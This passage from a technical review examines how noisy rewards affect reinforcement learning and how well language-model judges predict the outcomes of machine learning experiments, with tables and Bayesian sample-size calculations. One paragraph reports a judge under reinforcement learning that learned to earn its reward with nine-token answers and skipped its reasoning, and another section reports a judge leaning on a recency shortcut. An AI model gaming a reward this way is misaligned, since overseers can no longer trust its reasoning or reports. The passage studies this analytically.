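where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, bad answers disappear, and noise only slows this down. At $J = 0.5$ training takes about twice as many steps. If $J$ is negative, the bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise and found the same change of direction at $J = 0$.

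The slowdown of $1/J$ is smaller than the judge's $1/(1-2h)^2$ because the equation describes only the average update. Real groups are finite, so their updates vary around that average, and this noise matters more when $J$ is small.

The model also predicts that, even without noise, the most common good answer at the start crowds out the other good answers. Something similar happened to Si and colleagues' proposer, which converged on two simple changes that were already common among its ideas before training.

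### Experiments that disagree

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about how much noise reinforcement learning tolerates. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 Python problems, corrupting the test results used as reward, then used correct tests to score it on 90 other problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with wrong reference answers and on database queries with human errors. In one of several tests in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the checker's error rate depend on the answer's format.

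| Error in the reward | Result without correction |
|---|---|
| All rewards in a group flip together, 20% of the time (Plesner and colleagues) | within 1 point of clean training |
| The same, 30% of the time (Plesner and colleagues) | about 2 points lower |
| Each program's reward flips separately, 10% of the time (Plesner and colleagues) | best score 3.6 points lower |
| Errors depend on the answer's format (Cai and colleagues) | 2.7 points below the untrained model |
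| Wrong reference answer for every problem (Zhu and Kang) | 8.5–10% lower accuracy than with clean data |
| Human errors in 62% of database queries (Zhu and Kang) | 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy than with corrected data |

The first two rows offer only limited reassurance. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping a whole group also does relatively little harm, because it reverses the entire update without mixing up the comparisons between answers. With flip probability $p$, the expected advantages are $(1-2p)$ times the clean ones. Separate flips do mix up the comparisons within a group, and they did more damage at half the rate, although Plesner and colleagues had only two training runs for that row.

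Wrong reference answers are worse because they don't change between attempts. The same wrong answer earns a reward every time and the correct one never does, so $J$ is negative for that problem. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model itself had produced, so it could easily produce them again. The model's average reward was 149% higher than on clean data. Even 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5%, so they found no safe level of noise.

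Earlier work seemed to show that wrong answers do little harm. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data behind that claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

Whether correcting noisy rewards helps is also disputed. The simplest correction applies the logic of the corrected loss to a reward $\tilde R$, giving $(\tilde R - \rho_0)/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$, where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the checker's rates of false acceptance and false rejection. GRPO cancels this correction. Subtracting the group average removes $\rho_0$ from the numerator, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the denominator, leaving the update unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections without this normalisation. With format-dependent errors, two versions raised average accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2% and 31.9%. Zhu and Kang tested one of these versions with half of the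 reference answers wrong. It didn't consistently help, even though they gave it the true noise rate. The correction assumes that errors occur at random across problems, but a wrong reference answer affects the same problem every time.

### From mathematics problems to research

Some of the apparent tolerance to noise comes from a model's earlier training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the benchmark was in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to a side effect of how the algorithm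 limits its updates, or to the strength of the model, and the question remains open.

A model can't have memorised the result of an experiment that nobody has run, but training may lead a proposer to suggest more of the standard tricks it already knows. A useful control would be to shuffle the results among the ideas in each group before using them as rewards. If the proposer improves just as much with shuffled results, its improvement didn't come from learning which ideas work.

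Research rewards also contain the more harmful kinds of noise. Seed variance affects each idea separately, like the flips of individual programs' rewards. Errors from small scale, or from code that the implementer gets wrong every time, are most like wrong reference answers. For these errors, Zhu and Kang's results are probably a better guide than the 20% or 30% noise that Plesner and colleagues' models tolerated.

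Even noise that only slows learning can make training require too much compute in research. If an idea improves on the baseline by half the standard deviation across seeds and the reward records only whether it beat the baseline, $J$ is 0.28, and the model of Rad and colleagues implies about 3.6 times as many steps. Si and colleagues' 68 pretraining steps would become about 240, using over 100,000 GPU-hours. Each full training run by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 GPU-hours, roughly a seventh of what Si and colleagues needed for a single step.

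## What models have learned from recorded outcomes

Several groups have given models the recorded results of past experiments and measured how well the models then predict the results of new ones. A model can get better at this by learning which kinds of change tend to work, which would help it with a new problem, or by learning facts about one leaderboard or training recipe, which would help much less. A high score can be evidence of either, depending on how the test ideas differ from the recorded ones.

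### A judge trained on conference papers

Wen and colleagues trained their judge on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each contain at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the cut-off date of GPT-4.1's training data. Before predicting, the system searches for related papers from before that date and summarises them. Training raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. The same training raised the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the judge seems to need a base model that already contains a lot of knowledge about recent research.

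The judge sees each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right idea both times. A model that guesses at random each time would get 25% of pairs right, and one that guesses once per pair and repeats the answer would get 50%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than guessing, but a score of 51.9% could also come from a model that has some judgment and often changes its answer with the order. Part of the gain from training may therefore be greater consistency.

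On the 45 difficult pairs the experts judged, the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the experts' majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). If the two sets of answers are independent, the difference of 16 percentage points has a standard error of about 10, so it could be due to chance. Choosing the most accurate expert for each topic after seeing the results raises the experts' score to 27. The experts saw each pair in only one order, so the stricter rule does not apply to their score.

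Wen and colleagues also tested the judge on 35 unpublished ideas about prompting language models that researchers had already carried out. They paired each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties. The judge was right on 21 of the remaining 33 pairs (63.6%, 95% interval about 47% to 80%). They don't report how often the new idea beat its baseline, so we can't tell whether always picking the new idea, or always picking the baseline, would have done as well.

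The labels record which of two methods won on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. Researchers choose the baselines and benchmarks for their own papers, and they rarely publish ideas that failed. The 77% is therefore good evidence that the judge can predict what later papers will report, across several fields and in a period it had no data on. It is weaker evidence that the judge can predict how a laboratory's own untested ideas will turn out, since most of them would never reach a paper, and the 33 unpublished pairs are too few to show whether it can.

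### An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on leaderboards

Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,619 of their 11,488 leaderboard pairs and tested it on the other 869. It was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without training on the task. They used the same two-order rule as Wen and colleagues.

That rule explains why the untrained model scored below guessing. The paper reports 30% for untrained Llama 3.1 and 20.13% for untrained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. A model that always picks the first idea gets every pair wrong under this rule, because its answer changes when the ideas swap places. If Qwen3-8B picked the same idea in both orders on only 40% of pairs, and was right on half of those, it would score 20%. The low score therefore reflects position bias, not a preference for bad ideas. The trained models gave the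 same answer in both orders on more than 85% of pairs, so training removed most of this bias and also taught them something about ideas. GPT-5's score may also include a penalty for inconsistent answers, in which case the 16-point gap overstates the difference between its judgment and the trained model's.

The pairs are easier than a random sample. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differ by 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations of the scores on their leaderboard, give or take 0.2. This excludes every pair closer than 0.8 standard deviations, which is 43% of random pairs if a leaderboard's scores follow a normal distribution. Excluding them removes many of the labels that noise is most likely to reverse, but close pairs are also the ones where a researcher most needs help. The trained judge was right on 71% of pairs about 1 standard deviation apart and on 85% of those about 2 or 3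 apart.

The way the data is split also makes the test easier. Mule and colleagues put 80% of the ideas from each leaderboard and period in the training set and 20% in the test set. No idea appears in both, but the judge trains on other ideas from the same leaderboards and years, so it can learn, for example, which techniques did well on a particular question-answering benchmark in 2020.

The trained judge can also learn that newer ideas usually win. The newer idea was better in 55% of the test pairs and the older one in 21%, and in the rest both ideas were from the same year. Someone who always chose the newer idea, and guessed when the years matched, would be right on 67% of pairs, more than GPT-5. The descriptions contain no dates, but the techniques in them often reveal roughly when an idea appeared. The trained judge was right on 85% of pairs where the newer idea won, 70% where the older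 one won, and 65% of same-year pairs. It clearly learned more than a preference for new ideas, because that preference alone would get every pair where the older idea won wrong. But the 65% is probably the most relevant figure for a laboratory comparing this week's proposals.

Two other test sets measure how much of the skill transfers. One has 705 pairs from fields other than language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, all from papers published in 2024 or later. The other has 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied. The table includes a version of the judge that Mule and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering.

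| Test pairs | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained on labels | Trained to reason | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same leaderboards and years | 20.1% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Other fields, 2024 or later | 3.6% | 45.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| From Wen and colleagues | 2.7% | 63.4% | 67.5% | – |

In other fields, the small trained judge lost its entire 16-point lead over GPT-5. Part of its drop in accuracy came from the close pairs in that test set, but GPT-5 judged the same pairs, so the lost lead suggests that much of what the small judge had learned was about language benchmarks. Its 67.5% accuracy on the third set is more encouraging because none of that set's ideas appeared in training, although Wen and colleagues' own judge scored 77% on the published version of the set.

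The models' written reasoning is a poor guide to what they had learned. In one run of reinforcement learning without prior examples of reasoning, the answers shrank to nine tokens while the reward recovered to its earlier level, because the model had learned to earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. The version in the table did best on both outside test sets but often gave only superficial reasons, such as one idea being more recent.

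### Past experiments in the prompt

An experimenter can put records of past experiments into a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* tests this with 2,653 records from nine research set-ups. Producing the records took 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 GPU-hours each. Each set-up has a fixed reference recipe, budget and evaluation. Each record contains a change to the reference recipe, usually as code, and the measured gain. Claude Opus 5 reads the records and predicts the gain from a change it hasn't seen.

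The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured gains when the records come from the same set-up as the new changes. The simple regressions are a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar recorded changes, and ridge regression, which fits a weight to each feature of a change. The table gives the better result of the two.

| Set-up | Records in the prompt | Changes to predict | Opus 5, no records | Simple regression | Opus 5 with records |
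|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 100M parameters | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model, 170M | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics distillation, 1.7B | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for code, 7B | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Inference speed | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

On average, records raised the correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. If predictions and gains are normally distributed, this means ordering about 79% of pairs correctly instead of 68%. Even 34 records helped. All thirteen language models the researchers tried on the first set-up improved, and the weakest with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Letting Opus 5 reason for longer without records raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

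Some of this gain comes from knowledge specific to one set-up. A nearest-neighbour lookup involves no understanding of machine learning, yet on the first set-up it beat Opus 5 when Opus 5 had no records, because many of the new changes resembled recorded ones. The researchers describe removing near-duplicates from the records only for their tests across set-ups, so the tests within a set-up may include small variations on changes already in the prompt.

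The tests across set-ups are a better measure of general judgment. Each of five small pretraining set-ups is the target in turn, and Opus 5 predicts the effects of 71 changes to it after seeing 244 records from the other four. Those records exclude the 71 changes and their near-duplicates. The records raised the average correlation from 0.628 to 0.729, or from about 72% to 77% of pairs ordered correctly. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the five targets, though only barely for one of them. Both regressions did far worse than Opus 5 did without records, with average correlations of 0.36 and 0.25, so using records from another set-up requires some understanding of how the set-ups differ.

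Such records can mislead when the baseline differs. In four of the set-ups, adding the optimizer Muon or something similar mostly helped. The fifth, based on Karpathy's nanochat, already uses Muon in its reference recipe. The nearest-neighbour method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the result there by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The variant made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5 without records predicted that it would worsen the result by 0.035. The researchers don't give its prediction with records for this case, but across all the changes to this set-up, records raised its correlation from 0.57 to 0.71. A judge trained on outcomes without a description of the baseline could make the same mistake as the nearest-neighbour method, because adding Muon helps only if the baseline doesn't already use it.

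Records from other set-ups gave little practical help in choosing experiments. Each method picked 3 of 16 changes, and its regret was the gap between the best of its three and the best of the sixteen. In the set-up based on the Qwen3 architecture, records from the other set-ups cut Opus 5's regret by 78%, from 0.00094 to 0.00021 bits per byte. That drop is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.005 from repeating the reference run with new seeds. Random picks had a regret of 0.015, so Opus 5 had already avoided nearly all of the loss without records. Because each record comes from a single run, luck also partly determines which change counts as the best of the sixteen.

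A longer test on the 100-million-parameter set-up compared both kinds of record. Over eight rounds, each method chose 24 changes to run and received their results. Starting with 244 records from the same set-up raised the best gain found by 15.8%, compared with 11.6% for 244 records from the other set-ups. Records from the other set-ups therefore gave about three quarters of the benefit, though this estimate rests on five simulated searches that drew from one pool of 231 changes.

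The carry-over was between very similar set-ups. All five pretraining set-ups train models of roughly 100 to 190 million parameters, and the researchers score them on the same ten tasks. The records show how a change interacts with different recipes at that size. If an idea loses in small runs but wins in large ones, all the records would show it losing, and Opus 5 would have no reason from them to predict that it wins in large runs.

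### Learning from the prompt or by training

Putting records in the prompt does not change the model's weights. A laboratory can add a new result as soon as an experiment finishes, remove one that turns out to be wrong, and switch to a better model without collecting the data again. With 180 records from a single set-up, the prompt can include details that matter only in that set-up. But the records have to fit in the prompt, and the model has to process them again for every prediction. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, predictions for 16 changes cost about $6.30, compared with about $127 for one typical experiment. That is inexpensive for choosing which experiments to run, but the total would be substantial if the predictions were used to reward a proposer during reinforcement learning, which can take thousands of predictions per step in some designs.

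Training can use far more examples than a prompt can hold, and afterwards the model needs only the two descriptions to make each prediction. But training also changes the model in ways that are harder to inspect. Mule and colleagues had to sort their judge's answers to find out how much it relied on recency, and they would have to retrain it on different pairs to fix the problem.

The form of the training examples matters too. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning instead of on the labels alone, its accuracy was 48%, slightly lower than before training. Perhaps a model that can't yet predict outcomes mostly writes bad explanations, even when its answer happens to be right.

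None of these studies compares the two methods on the same records. The judges were trained on thousands of outcomes from hundreds of problems, taken from papers and leaderboards, while Opus 5 was given a few hundred outcomes from one to four set-ups. The differences between their results could come from the data, the base models or the way the models learned. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* leaves to future work both training a model on its records and comparing that approach with the prompt.

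### Predicting without records

Bansal and colleagues measured how well current models predict experimental results before seeing any records from a set-up. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a data science contest site. The researchers excluded 19 ideas with failed runs or unusable predictions, leaving 269. Five models saw the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the code change, and predicted the new score. To compare tasks, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of changes on that task.

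| Predicting model | $R^2$ | Correct direction | Average predicted change per unit of actual change | Average actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

$R^2$ is the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. The last column is calculated from the study's results, not reported there, using the fact that the two slopes multiply to $R^2$.

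Bansal and colleagues correctly conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, the best model predicted a gain of about 1.2 on average. Even an ideal forecaster would show this pattern, because someone who can't foresee everything about an experiment should predict values closer to the average than the actual outcomes. For a forecaster whose predictions are right on average at every level, the slope in the fourth column would equal $R^2$. Every model's slope is higher than its $R^2$, so the predictions are, if anything, too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1 standard deviation, the real gain averages about 0.8. A laboratory that uses these predictions without adjustment would therefore expect too much from the ideas with the highest predictions.

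The best model correctly predicted whether an idea would improve or worsen the score 82% of the time, eight points above a baseline of about 74%. The baseline comes from how the ideas were generated. Bansal and colleagues asked the proposing models to improve the score with half of the ideas and to worsen it, in a plausible way, with the other half. Someone who knew only which request each idea came from would be right about 74% of the time by assuming that it had its intended effect. The predicting models didn't have that information. An agent that chooses what to run next has only ideas that are meant to help, and telling which of those will help is probably harder than telling them apart from ideas meant to do harm.

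### The square-root rule

A judge doesn't have to predict every outcome well to be useful for choosing one idea from many. Suppose that predictions and gains follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, so that $R^2 = \rho^2$. Let the gains have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected gain $g$ of an idea whose prediction $f$ lies $z$ standard deviations above the average prediction is then

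$$E[g \mid z] = \mu + \rho\,s\,z.$$

Among $K$ ideas, the highest prediction lies $\kappa_K$ standard deviations above the average, where $\kappa_K$ is again the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. The chosen idea's expected lead over the average idea is therefore $\rho\,\kappa_K\,s$. The best idea's lead is $\kappa_K\,s$, so the share that the judge captures is

$$\frac{\rho\,\kappa_K\,s}{\kappa_K\,s} = \rho = \sqrt{R^2}.$$

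With $R^2 = 0.49$, the judge's choice captures 70% of the best idea's lead over the average idea, however many ideas there are. If there are 16 ideas and their gains have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best idea leads the average by 1.77 points and the judge's choice leads it by 1.24. Kimi K3, with an $R^2$ of 0.13, would still capture 36% of the best idea's lead, or 0.64 points.

The same rule applies to choosing by a single experiment, with reliability in place of $R^2$. At a reliability of 0.2, as in the earlier example with a shared baseline, running every idea once and picking the top result would capture 45% of the best idea's true lead. A judge whose predictions correlate at 0.7 with the true gains would do better, capturing 70% without running anything.

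A model's predictions also correlate more strongly with true gains than with recorded results, because the reliability of the recorded results caps the measured $R^2$. If the reliability of Bansal and colleagues' single runs were 0.8, for example, the best model's measured correlation of 0.7 would imply a correlation of $0.7/\sqrt{0.8} = 0.78$ with the true gains.

However, the rule needs an $R^2$ measured on the ideas the judge has to choose between. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 on one competition and 0.39 on another, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 down to 0.02. At 0.02, the idea GPT-6 Astra rated highest would capture only about 14% of the best idea's lead. Leaving out the ideas meant to do harm would probably also lower $R^2$. The rule also assumes normal distributions. With heavy-tailed payoffs, an $R^2$ measured on ordinary ideas doesn't show whether the judge would recognise a rare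 breakthrough.

More reasoning helped the stronger models, raising Opus 5.5's $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49. Removing the code change from the prompt lowered the scores of the three best models, though mostly within the margin of error. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models overrate their own ideas. The predictions use no results beyond the current score, so they look more like general judgment than knowledge of one set-up. But people have discussed these competitions online for years, and the models may have read which approaches worked. All eight competitions are also small problems.

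### Predictions that decide what to run

A more direct test of a judge is whether an agent that uses it gets better results. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a judge to an agent that improves machine learning solutions step by step. At each step, the agent writes 15 possible changes to its best solution so far. The judge compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes the changes and judges them, with no training for either task. In each comparison, it can see earlier solutions from the same search and their scores.

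Foster and colleagues gave the agent 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks and repeated every task ten times. They scored results on a scale where 0 is the worst score of any agent and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent picks among 15 changes | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By the model's judgment | 0.711 |
| By the model's judgment after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
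| By running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

A real agent could not achieve the result in the last row, because only the chosen run counts towards the 24 hours. The row gives an upper limit on how much better choices could improve results when the agent always takes the best immediate step. The model's judgment alone provided 42% of that improvement, and adding pilot experiments raised this to 70%. Both versions needed about 15 hours to match what random choice achieved in 24. The pilot experiments took up part of the 24 hours, which slowed the agent early on but led to a better result by the end.

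Foster and colleagues developed their method on image, video and audio tasks and tested it on text and tables, so the improvement from judgment alone probably doesn't come from knowledge of particular tasks. But the model sees scores from the current search, so its choices combine general knowledge with what the agent has just learned about the task. The further gain from pilot experiments comes from observing new small-scale outcomes, so it isn't evidence of better judgment before an experiment is run.

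The labels on the 1,000 pairs that Foster and colleagues used for development have a different problem. They wanted to reward changes that lead to good solutions later, so they labeled as better the change whose descendants reached the highest test score. But the original agent built further on changes that scored well early, which gave those changes more chances to produce a good descendant, a bias that Foster and colleagues acknowledge. A judge trained on these labels would partly learn to predict which changes the original agent preferred. Foster and colleagues also dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, which makes the labels less noisy and, as with the leaderboard pairs, the choices easier.

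Forecasting can also improve during a single project. In *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents worked over many rounds to improve the training data for a fixed training recipe. In one extra run per task, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-3 had to predict the score before every round after the first. On a task that trains a text search model, GPT-5.6-Sol's predictions were off by an average of 0.64 points on a 100-point scale and Kimi-3's by 1.55. Their predictions became more accurate after the first few rounds.

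The scores changed slowly, which makes small errors like these easier to achieve. In the ordinary runs of this task, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by an average of about half a point per round until it reached its best, and Kimi-3's by about 0.9 points. Predicting the previous round's score each time might therefore have been nearly as accurate, but Yuan and colleagues don't report that comparison. The improvement is best explained as growing familiarity with one set-up, since the recipe never changes and each prediction follows the results of earlier rounds.

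Agents did not do better research when they had to make predictions. In four of the six runs with predictions, the best score was below the average best score of three ordinary runs. The gap was widest on the task of teaching a model new facts, where Kimi-3 reached 48.9 with predictions and between 58.0 and 62.4 without them. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 47.5 with predictions, also below all three of its ordinary runs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that forecasting may be an extra burden on the agent. One run per task is too few to establish this, but an agent that accurately forecasts its own next score won't necessarily choose better experiments.

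## How many outcomes it takes to improve on an expert prior

Training a judge on outcomes is worth the compute only if the judge then predicts better than a skilled researcher who has not seen those outcomes. The number of outcomes this takes depends on how much the researcher already knows, how noisy the outcomes are and how many separate things there are to learn. A simple Bayesian model can calculate the number from these three quantities. The inputs used here are invented, so the result illustrates how the number depends on them and is not a forecast for any laboratory.

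### The worth of an opinion, in experiments

Statisticians express the strength of an opinion as a prior effective sample size, which is the number of observations that would give someone with almost no prior knowledge as much information as the opinion contains. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* uses this measure for doctors' opinions about treatments and attributes the definition to Morita and colleagues.

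If each observation has variance $v$ and the expert's estimate has error variance $t^2$, the estimate is worth $v/t^2$ observations, so the same estimate is worth more when outcomes are noisier. As *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) explains, the best combined estimate is a weighted average of the expert's estimate and the data, with weights proportional to $v/t^2$ and the number of observations. In *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, the experts' estimate of a drug's effect on Crohn's disease had a standard deviation of 1.70. That estimate is worth about 5 patients if results have a standard deviation of 3.5, and 22 patients if the standard deviation is 8.

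An expert on research ideas has to know many effects at once. Suppose that $d$ features describe each idea, such as whether it changes the optimizer or adds regularisation, and that the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. The true gain of idea $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j x_{ij} + u_i,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the effect of feature $j$ and $u_i$ is peculiar to the idea, so no general rule predicts it. The expert has an estimate of every $\beta_j$, each with error variance $t^2$. For someone trying to learn the effects, both $u_i$ and the noise in the runs get in the way, so $v$ is the sum of their variances. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the general formulas for this model. If the tested ideas balance the features perfectly, the error variance of each effect after $n$ outcomes is

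$$\frac{1}{1/t^2+n/v} = t^2\,\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{v}{t^2}.$$

After $n_0$ outcomes, the learnable error has halved. Removing 90% of it takes $9n_0$.

### A worked example with 50 features

Let true gains have a variance of 1, and let the expert explain 0.4 of it. Another 0.3 is learnable, and the last 0.3 is peculiar to each idea. With 50 features, $t^2 = 0.3/50 = 0.006$. Each idea gets one run and its own baseline run, and the difference has a noise variance of 2, so $v = 2.3$ and

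$$n_0 = \frac{2.3}{0.006} \approx 383.$$

After 383 ideas, a judge that starts from the expert's estimates explains 0.55 of the variance instead of 0.40. If everything is normally distributed, this raises its accuracy on random pairs of ideas from 72% to 77%. Unlimited data would raise it only to 82%, because the judge can never predict the peculiar part. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets* (2021) proves a similar limit for a more flexible kind of model. If part of the target lies outside what the model can represent, the error stays constant no matter how much data there is.

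A judge that starts without the expert's estimates and knows only how large effects typically are needs 219 outcomes to match the expert and 602 to explain 0.55. A laboratory could measure the first number directly. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a test for weather forecasts by language models, counting how many real observations a model fitted only to data needs to match the forecast. The number can be low in small problems. On one simple task in *AutoElicit* (2024), estimates from language models cut the error about tenfold after 5 examples and made no difference after 20.

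The formula slightly underestimates how many outcomes are needed, because a random sample of ideas doesn't balance the features perfectly, so errors about one feature affect the estimates of others. A standard approximation adds the remaining learnable error, here 0.15, to the noise, which raises the estimate from 383 outcomes to 408. The correction matters more when noise is low. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression* gives one low-noise example in which a lower bound on the error is very loose.

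### More ideas or more repeats

Repeating each idea reduces only the noise from the runs, and the peculiar part stays.

| Design | Variance $v$ per idea | Ideas needed to explain 0.55 | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per arm | 2.3 | 383 | 383 |
| Four runs per arm | 0.8 | 133 | 533 |
| No measurement noise | 0.3 | 50 | – |

Running each idea four times reduces the number of ideas needed by two thirds but raises the total number of runs by 39%. With the correction for random samples, the three designs need 408, 158 and 75 ideas. To learn general rules, a laboratory should therefore spread its runs over as many ideas as it can.

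The best number of repeats per idea is higher when ideas are expensive to implement. If writing the code for one idea costs as much as $c$ pairs of runs, the best number is about $\sqrt{2c/0.3}$. One pair per idea is best only if $c$ is below 0.3, and at $c=1$ the best number is two or three. For experiments that take dozens of GPU-hours, a language model's code probably costs much less than 0.3 pairs of runs.

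Confirming that one idea is a winner requires repeated runs of that idea. A judge that explains 0.55 of the variance in ideas' gains leaves 0.45 unexplained for a new idea. Sixteen pairs of runs on that idea reduce this to 0.10, while another 383 pairs on other ideas reduce it only to 0.40.

### The compute

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* used about 65 GPU-hours per recorded outcome. At that rate, 383 outcomes take about 25,000 GPU-hours if ideas within each set-up share a reference, as they do in that paper. Giving every idea its own baseline run of the same size would double the total to about 50,000.

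Sharing the baseline lowers $v$ to 1.3, so the judge needs only 217 ideas with one run each, or about 14,000 GPU-hours. The total also depends on the kind of research. The average record took 16 GPU-hours for inference settings and 407 for reinforcement learning on code, so 217 outcomes would take between 3,500 and 88,000 GPU-hours. With the 25-minute pretraining runs of Si and colleagues, 217 outcomes would take about 720 GPU-hours, though such short runs may be more biased.

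Records that contain only which idea won carry less information than measured gains, so a judge needs more of them.

### Stronger experts, more features and near-copies

If $L$ is the learnable part of the variance, the expert's error variance per feature is $L/d$, so

$$n_0 = \frac{v\,d}{L}.$$

The number of outcomes needed to improve on an expert prior grows in proportion to the number of features. It also grows as the expert gets better, because the expert's errors are smaller and harder to detect.

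| Expert and problem | Outcomes to halve the learnable error | Explained share, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Weak expert, 50 features | 192 | 0.10 → 0.40 |
| Original example | 383 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| Strong expert, 50 features | 1,150 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Original expert, 10 features | 77 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| Original expert, 500 features | 3,833 | 0.40 → 0.55 |

Near-copies of an idea count as repeats. If a proposer submits four versions of each idea, all with the same features and the same peculiar part, 383 pairs of runs cover only 96 ideas, and the judge explains 0.53 instead of 0.55. The loss is greater if the proposer keeps submitting the same few changes, because the judge then learns nothing about the other features.

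Features that usually appear together are harder to learn about, because the results don't show which of them caused the gain. Experts also misjudge their effects. Zou and Liu asked language models for the effect of each feature with the others held constant, and much of the models' error came from giving each feature's effect without accounting for the others. A researcher who remembers that recipes with a certain optimizer did well may make the same mistake if those recipes also had better data. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) shows that when the unknown quantities depend on one another, the number of observations a prior is nominally based on can differ from the number it is worth.

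### An expert who is too sure

The calculation so far assumes that the judge knows how wrong the expert tends to be. In *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025) argue that most measures of a prior's worth do not take the data into account, so every prior counts as beneficial.

Suppose the expert's error variance per feature is 0.006, but the expert claims 0.001 and the judge believes it. The judge then gives the expert's estimates six times the weight they deserve, and halving the error takes 1,077 outcomes instead of 383. By Zou and Liu's formula, an estimate with true error variance $t^2$ and claimed variance $c^2$ beats ignoring the expert altogether only up to

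$$n = \frac{v}{t^2-2c^2},$$

which is 575 outcomes here. If the claimed variance is at least half the true one, using the expert's estimates is always better than ignoring them.

Zou and Liu use the data to decide how far to trust the expert, choosing the prior variance under which the observed results would have been most likely. When the prior was wrong, this reduced the harm relative to a standard uninformed prior to about a quarter of what it had been. But learning how far to trust an expert also takes data. In the worked example, the estimate of $t^2$ has a standard error of about 0.0058 with 100 outcomes, nearly as large as $t^2$, and 0.0024 with 383. A laboratory therefore learns how good its expert is at about the same time as its data become as informative as the expert.

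### A bias from small runs

Small runs may misstate the effects of features, for instance by making regularisation look too useful. Suppose these errors are fixed, independent of the expert's, and account for a variance of $B$ across ideas. If the judge doesn't know about them, its remaining learnable error after $n$ outcomes is

$$L(1-w) + B\,w^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+n_0}.$$

The first term falls as the judge gives the data more weight $w$, and the second rises.

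| Outcomes | Explained share, no bias | $B = 0.1$ | $B = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 230 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 383 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 1,150 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 3,450 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

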